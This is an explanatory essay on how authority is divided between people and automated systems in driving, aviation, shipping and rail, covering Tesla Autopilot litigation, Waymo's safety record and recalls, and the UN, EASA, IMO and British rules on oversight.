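Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system whose name, stated purpose and actual use did not match. In 2019 IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers only the names of several systems and asked what they thought would be safe to do while using them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Tesla told drivers in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention. It also said there that the steering function was meant for motorways and similar roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

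In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on an ordinary road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went straight through a T-junction at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The claimants argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let people use it on roads it was not meant for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said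 it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Dividing the blame was reasonable. McGee was careless, but a manufacturer should expect such carelessness, and the car could have used its location to block Autopilot on that road. He was not unusual. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes involving Autopilot and reported in 2024 that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention.

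California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted the decision but gave Tesla time to change its marketing to avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so it would not suspend the licence. Tesla went to court the same month to reverse the finding of false advertising. Its more advanced system is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which includes the driver's job in the name.

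### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs level 4 taxis and gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on city streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two rows below follow from its published percentages and differences:

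| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. Its figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

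That last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because reporting varies from place to place. But removing it would reduce the difference in injury crashes only from 82 to about 74 percent.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. Company reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. IIHS adds that its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

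The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. This helps to explain the weaker result for rear-end crashes in the table, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

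Critics object more to the comparison with average human drivers than to how crashes are counted. Those drivers include people who are drunk or half asleep, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. Older cars also make the human figures worse. Waymo describes a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars still had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

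Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another objection. He told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not apply to its current cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This is a fair warning about any single update, but it is weaker as an objection to the whole record, because the fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up a large part of the total.

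### Why mileage proves little about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance that cars would have to cover without a death to show a lower rate is

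*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Having an 80 percent chance of showing a true improvement of 20 percent would take about 11 billion.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the lowest of these figures, which applies only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not at fault, but Waymo's comparison ignores fault, so the crash counts. With one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Average US drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, and by chance they would be involved in one or none about 21 percent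 of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths.

Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to a small improvement. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 percent below the average, it would probably take only about 580 million miles to show that its cars were safer. Until they have driven that far, the best evidence is indirect. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had 58. It would be surprising if cars that avoided so many of these crashes were just as likely as human drivers to kill people, but a rare fault that only causes fatal crashes could still be hidden in the total.

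### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, Sataua reports. Waymo had started offering passengers freeway trips in California only a year earlier.

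Waymo paused rides twice in 2026. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones near Phoenix six times in April, including five times on one day, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled its cars and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Its cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

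The ban is consistent with Waymo's crash figures, which exclude freeways and count only collisions. Waymo reported no collisions from these events. A car that passes a road crew at speed without hitting anyone endangers the crew but doesn't add to the injury count.

Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways while letting them continue on city streets, where the evidence is good, was a proportionate response, even if nobody can say whether the cars are worse than human drivers without knowing how often humans enter closed lanes. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly separate, whereas every Waymo runs similar software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too, which may be why seven cars made the same mistake on one day. The DMV had also already given the company a chance to correct the fault.

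NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the earlier incidents. Sometimes the car failed to recognise the construction zone, and so did not detect that conditions had changed. Better recognition of cones would fix this, but not the second cause, which was that the car sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

### The recalls

Since December 2025 Waymo has issued at least five recalls over how its cars drive. Recalls of this kind are usually done by software update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

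| Recall | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for school buses, then moved off while the lights were still flashing | Software update |
| Spring 2026 | Drove into flooded roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps while Waymo worked on a lasting fix |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Changes to the system, after which entries continued |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips until Waymo finds a fix |
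| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. In the flood and November freeway recalls, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves. It can do this quickly because it owns every car. Tesla could not have done the same without taking away something its customers had paid for.

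But a city taxi can't exclude school buses from its ODD. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's December 2025 update worked, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

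### What remote staff decide

A Waymo car can request help from a remote worker when it encounters a confusing situation. In a 2024 description of this service, the company compared it to phoning a friend. The worker sees the car's camera feeds and can answer a question, such as whether cones have closed a lane, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The worker does not drive the car with a remote steering wheel and pedals, and the car's software can reject the suggestion.

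When a remote worker helps a driverless car, the usual roles in augmentation are reversed, because the person advises and the AI is supposed to decide. But the person's answer can determine what the car does. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

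A worker answering a question like this has less information than a driver at the scene, and may have only seconds to understand a street they have never seen. When the car is unsure whether a bus has stopped, it would be safer for it to treat the bus as stopped whatever the worker says, even though this would sometimes hold up traffic. Waymo points to an independent audit that found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice. But crash totals for the whole service don't measure how often workers give wrong answers. Seeded errors would be a good way to find out.

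Reimer argues that companies should be more open about the many people their "highly automated" cars depend on behind the scenes. Without an accurate account, passengers and regulators can't tell whether a mistake came from the software, the worker or the way the two communicate.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The text for countries that approve vehicles, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

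The rules have four main parts, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes from the draft:

- **Safety management:** the manufacturer must manage safety from development until after the cars are on the road, with internal and independent audits.
- **Safety case:** it must define the ODD and argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Testing:** it must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
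- **Monitoring in service:** it must track how the cars perform, report safety problems to the authorities and learn from them.

Cars must also record data that investigators can retrieve. Overall, a system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

The rules set no numerical pass mark and rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on fixed tests. This makes sense for driving, since a manufacturer could tune its cars to pass any fixed list of situations. But it depends heavily on the judgement of the authority that reviews the safety case. An authority with too few experts might approve a case based on false assumptions and discover this only after cars make mistakes on the road, such as driving between traffic cones.

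People keep several roles under the rules. Police officers can direct a driverless car, and the manufacturer must ensure that it responds. Guidance proposed by Britain and published on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers meet part of this duty by using remote staff or letting the officer drive. Some systems rely on a "fallback user", a person in the car who must take over when asked.

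The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wants that role to be clear and the same everywhere. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and warns against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise. The details are still changing. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group pointed out that one clause could seem to require a car to give up control whenever the user asks. Their amendment, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, would let certain systems begin the handover only if they detect that the user is available to drive, which might rule out someone who has just woken up and reached for the wheel.

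The rules will not change US law by themselves, and Sidley, a law firm, thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its regulations. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard. The government must set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make British roads safer overall. It has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

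A careful and competent driver is safer than an average one. If drunk, tired and distracted drivers covered 10 percent of the miles but had half of the injury crashes, everyone else would have a crash rate 44 percent below the average. If that were true where Waymo operates, its cars would have about 68 percent fewer injury crashes than careful drivers, compared with 82 percent fewer than all drivers. That would still be a large advantage, but the real figure is uncertain because nobody has measured how many miles impaired people drive.

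The standard could apply to particular manoeuvres as well as to totals. A careful driver doesn't drive between cones into a closed lane, and a fleet that keeps doing so might fail the standard on freeways even if it had very few crashes elsewhere. Regulators will have to decide how far a good average can make up for a mistake that no competent person would make. They should be reluctant to accept that trade-off, at least when the manufacturer could remove the danger by narrowing the ODD.

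The Act also sets out who is responsible for the driving. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company behind the system must answer to the regulator instead. If the car asks the user to take over, the user becomes responsible once a set period has passed. Whether this is fair depends on the length of the period. A person who needs 26 seconds to take over but gets only ten would be responsible for a car they did not yet control.

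The Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, unless the government has authorised it as self-driving. Once that part of the Act is in force, a company that sells a level 2 system in Britain under a name like "Full Self-Driving Capability" could be prosecuted even if no one has crashed.

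## Aircraft, ships and trains

If an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilot to climb, the pilot must climb, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered a descent. The master of an autonomous ship may override its navigation software. A train driver can go slower than the protection system allows, but not faster. Aviation, shipping and rail divide authority between people and automated systems differently because they differ in how much time people have to act, how fully engineers can specify the operating conditions, and whether a vehicle can make itself safe by stopping.

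### Europe's four levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists four levels. The subdivisions in the table come from the 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper on AI. The requirements for Level 3 come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the 2026 edition.

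| Level | The AI's part | The person's part | What EASA proposes to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyses data in the background, with no link to a decision | None | An analysis of safety, security and ethics, as at every level |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Adds to what the user perceives (1A) or helps the user choose (1B) | Makes every decision and carries it out | Explanations the user can understand in time to use them |
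| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Can choose and carry out actions, for the user's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversees the AI, can override it at any time and stays accountable | A workable human role, with full oversight and override |
| 3: advanced automation | Has full authority to decide and act | Watches from a distance (3A) or takes no part (3B) | Remote oversight, or independent software that does the watching |

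Level 1 is augmentation and Level 3 is replacement. Level 2 can be either, depending on whether the software waits for the pilot to approve a new route or flies it unless the pilot objects.

These requirements are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed a rule that would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation specifications. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal is to apply the specifications to each part of aviation. The June 2026 concept paper adds Level 3. EASA (2026) said in its announcement of the paper that Level 3 systems open the way to operations in which the user is remote or absent.

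Using independent software to supervise a Level 3 system would be an odd way to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about oversight by people. EASA has some freedom because, under the Act, it has to take Article 14 into account when writing aviation rules rather than apply it directly. But a software supervisor that uses the same sensors as the system it watches may miss the same things.

The levels measure only authority, so EASA also grades each system by how much harm its failure could do. In 2024 EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in the two most critical classes of aircraft component, whatever its level. The 2025 proposal also sets an initial cap on criticality, and it bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*.

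The concept paper softens this approach with a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, not the accidents it prevents. According to mefby, an AI shown to make flying safer overall could now qualify for an assurance standard one level lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The exception is wise because the benefit is an estimate and a crash can't be undone.

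EASA also suggests questions for regulators to ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system. One is "What should the system not be used for?" A useful answer might be that software for choosing a diversion airport must not be used after an engine failure, because its training data included no engine failures. A link that switches the software off when an engine stops could enforce this limit. The answer "anything unsafe" would not rule out any specific use. Another question is whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

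The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the "sole decision-making authority". Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also know how often a flight departs from the plan. They do already give up that authority in one situation, a practice adopted because of an accident.

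### Why pilots obey the machine in a near collision

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their distance and height from the replies, and divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. It first warns the pilots about the other aircraft. Then, about 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it instructs them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are still about 16 kilometres apart 35 seconds before they meet, often too far for the crews to judge each other's path by eye.

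On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying dozens of Russian schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Technicians were working on the equipment, so he had no visual alert of conflicts and no working main telephone line. The last minute went as follows:

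| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 36 to 0 | The Boeing's crew follow TCAS; the Tupolev's crew keep descending, and the controller repeats his instruction |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The aircraft could have been separated if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. German investigators found that the rules on which to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

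In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre against it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

The rule rightly takes the decision away from both the controller and the pilots. The controller at Überlingen saw a radar picture that refreshed every few seconds, and didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. The pilots could not see the whole situation. Most importantly, the manoeuvre works only if both crews follow their instructions, because a pilot who makes a sensible choice alone can still hit an aircraft whose crew obeyed. If each crew used its own judgement and departed from the instruction in 10 percent of encounters, at least one crew would depart from it in 19 percent.

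Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre by hand, but the TCAS instruction determines what they do, so the system replaces their judgement even though they remain at the controls. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. TCAS has this authority only for a climb or descent lasting well under a minute, after which the crew return to the controller's instructions. Engineers also wrote the rules that TCAS follows and could test them on a vast number of simulated encounters. After the Überlingen collision, they improved its ability to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

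### The code for autonomous ships

People usually have more time to make decisions on ships. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide code for ships that software or people ashore can operate. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect for cargo ships on 1 July, but countries do not have to apply it.

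The code covers technology "augmenting or replacing functions otherwise performed by onboard crew". The phrase refers to the crew's tasks rather than to human judgement, so it includes remote control that lets an officer ashore replace a helmsman on board, even though no AI makes a decision. Under the code, the ship's documents should therefore identify, for each mode of operation, which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it, where they are, and who or what else takes part.

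The code divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, the same four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000. For a hypothetical cargo ship, the statement might include:

| Function | Near the harbour | In open water |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lookout | Remote officer, using cameras | Software, with a remote officer supervising |
| Avoiding collisions | Remote officer | Software, which the officer can override |
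| Changing the voyage plan | Software proposes, master approves | Software proposes, master approves |

The last row reflects a rule in the IMO's code that navigation software may not use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The master is therefore in the loop for the voyage plan, when there is time to think, but can be on the loop when the ship turns to avoid a fishing boat.

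Every ship must have one human master responsible for it at any given time, in whatever mode it operates. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship must be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct what people and software did, and the operator must keep them for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate a collision but may be too short to discover that officers have gradually stopped checking the software.

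### A master who cannot act

The code makes it easy to name the responsible person. Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the greater danger is a capability gap, in which a master has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. A master in that position could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

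Suppose a master ashore supervises three ships, and one of them raises an alarm while the master is dealing with another. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 460 metres a minute. If the master needs five minutes to understand the situation, the ship travels 2.3 kilometres in that time, and so does another ship approaching at the same speed. By then, even an override button that works perfectly may be too late to prevent a collision.

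IMO's code calls for "ample time and sufficient information". As an example, it says that a centre approved to control one ship may need its approval reviewed if it adds a second. But the code's provisions on oversight don't specify how many minutes count as "ample", and they leave staffing plans for several ships to the countries that certify them. Under the code, operators should also always be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Bainbridge's work on people who supervise automatic systems suggests that this is a lot to expect.

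Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, countries must require ships' masters to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can send an uncrewed ship towards a sinking boat, but nobody is on board to throw a rope. Leite Neves da Luz points out that the code therefore requires plans for rescue and equipment that works without a crew. If the equipment fails, the master cannot help, despite being legally required to.

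The argument is based on a reading of the code, not on accidents, because few such ships exist. Kasimatis, who works for DNV, a company that checks and certifies ships, describes one in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* has operated under human supervision since 2022. Kasimatis expects decision-support tools and limited remote control to spread well before fully autonomous international voyages.

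Countries will now test the code in use. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a framework for this trial phase was due to begin in December 2026 and work on a binding version in 2028. IMO expects to adopt the binding code by 1 July 2030 and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Leite Neves da Luz proposes that the trials study failed overrides, lost connections and competing alarms instead of just counting voyages without accidents. This would test the capability gap much better, because the master doesn't need to intervene on an uneventful voyage.

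### Brakes that overrule the driver

On many railways, a machine can overrule the driver. Automatic train protection receives the distance to the next stopping point or speed limit from equipment on the track. It then calculates the highest speed from which the train could still slow down in time. For a stop at distance *d* with a braking rate *a*, that speed is

*v* = √(2*ad*)

With a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train 800 metres from a red signal may travel at up to about 120 kilometres an hour, and one 400 metres away at about 85. Real systems add margins for slopes and delays. A driver who goes too fast gets a warning, and if the train doesn't slow down, the system applies the brakes. The driver can still decide to go slower than the system allows, but not faster.

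In July 2013 a train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela, Spain, at about 180 kilometres an hour, more than twice the limit, and around 80 people died. The driver had been on the phone to the conductor. The protection system in use there enforced red signals but not the speed limit on that curve.

Railways describe how much of the driving is automatic in grades:

| Grade | Who drives | Who deals with the unexpected | Example |
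|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Most trams |
| 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Many main lines |
| 2 | System, between stations | Driver, who watches the track | London's Victoria line |
| 3 | System | Attendant on board | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | System | System and control-room staff | Copenhagen Metro |

At Grade 2, as in a level 2 car, the driver watches while the machine drives, but the railway keeps most hazards off the track.

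Automation replaced drivers on metros decades before it did in taxis because a metro's surroundings are easier to control. The operator can build tunnels, fences and platform doors, so the system doesn't have to recognise a child who runs after a ball. The train can't swerve, so the system only has to control its speed, and the signalling system tracks every other train. Engineers can therefore write the rules out in full and check them. If something fails, the train can usually stop, although a burning train in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station.

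### Obstacles on open lines

Main lines have level crossings, fallen trees, livestock and trespassers. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains on open track in Western Australia since 2019, but they carry no passengers and cross country where very few people live. Elsewhere, a driverless train would need a system to watch the track in the driver's place, probably using machine learning.

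Lefebvre Renard and colleagues explain why railways don't yet trust AI with this job. Rail standards set a tolerable rate of dangerous failures for each function. In the Copenhagen Metro, speed control has the strictest rating, which allows less than one such failure in 100 million hours. The rating for the doors allows up to ten times as many. AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which the researchers say is too low.

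The two figures measure different things, but they can be compared by assuming how often a train meets a dangerous obstacle. If this happens once in 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1 percent of obstacles fails dangerously once in a million hours, 100 times too often for the strictest rating. To meet that rating, it would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000 obstacles. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 independent tests without a miss, on obstacles like those trains actually meet.

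False alarms matter too. If the software examines ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one image per million, it will stop the train unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Each stop delays the trains behind and can throw standing passengers to the floor.

One technique that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend gives a mathematical guarantee about small disturbances, such as noise in an image. Let *f*(*x*) be the software's score for image *x*, with a positive score meaning an obstacle. Engineers can design the model so that changing the image by an amount *δ* never changes the score by more than *K* times the size of *δ*. The answer for that image then can't flip unless the disturbance is at least

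|*f*(*x*)| / *K*

If this margin is small, the train can slow down or alert a person. But a large margin guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Software can mistake a fallen tree for a shadow and still have a large margin.

Human drivers don't meet the standard implied by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who write that an obstacle on the rails leaves no room for error. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 990 metres to stop, and at night a driver often can't see that far. Drivers therefore hit some obstacles they noticed, as well as some they missed. A detector with a longer range could prevent some of these collisions even if it never met the strictest rating, as long as the driver stayed and kept watching.

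### Time, conditions and somewhere to stop

These examples show why having little time to act does not by itself justify replacing a person:

| Decision | Time to act | Can engineers specify the conditions? | Can the vehicle stop safely? | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | Seconds | Largely | No | TCAS |
| Diverting an airliner with a sick passenger | Minutes or more | Poorly | No | Captain |
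| Approving a ship's voyage plan | Usually hours | Partly | Depends on the place | Master |
| Braking for a red signal | Seconds | Almost fully | Usually | Driver, until the protection system brakes |
| Braking for an obstacle on an open line | Seconds | Poorly | Usually | Driver |

TCAS and train protection both act within seconds, and engineers could write down in advance what each should do. An obstacle on an open line leaves just as little time to react, but nobody can list everything that might lie on the track. The railway could still let AI apply the brakes but not declare the line clear. An unnecessary stop usually does limited harm, and the driver would remain responsible for whatever the AI missed.

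An airliner has no such option and must keep flying when its software meets conditions that nobody foresaw. This is a strong reason to keep pilots on board, even though autopilots do most of the flying. A ship can slow down, anchor or hold its position, but if it drifts in a storm or a busy channel, it endangers itself and others. Under IMO's code, fallback states should therefore be planned in advance, and more than one should be available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need.

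Engineers can sometimes create a substitute for a safe stop. In 2020, US regulators approved Garmin's Autoland for a small aircraft. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, the system chooses an airport, lands there and stops on the runway. This helps where a suitable runway is nearby, but an airliner over the mid-Atlantic may be hours from one.
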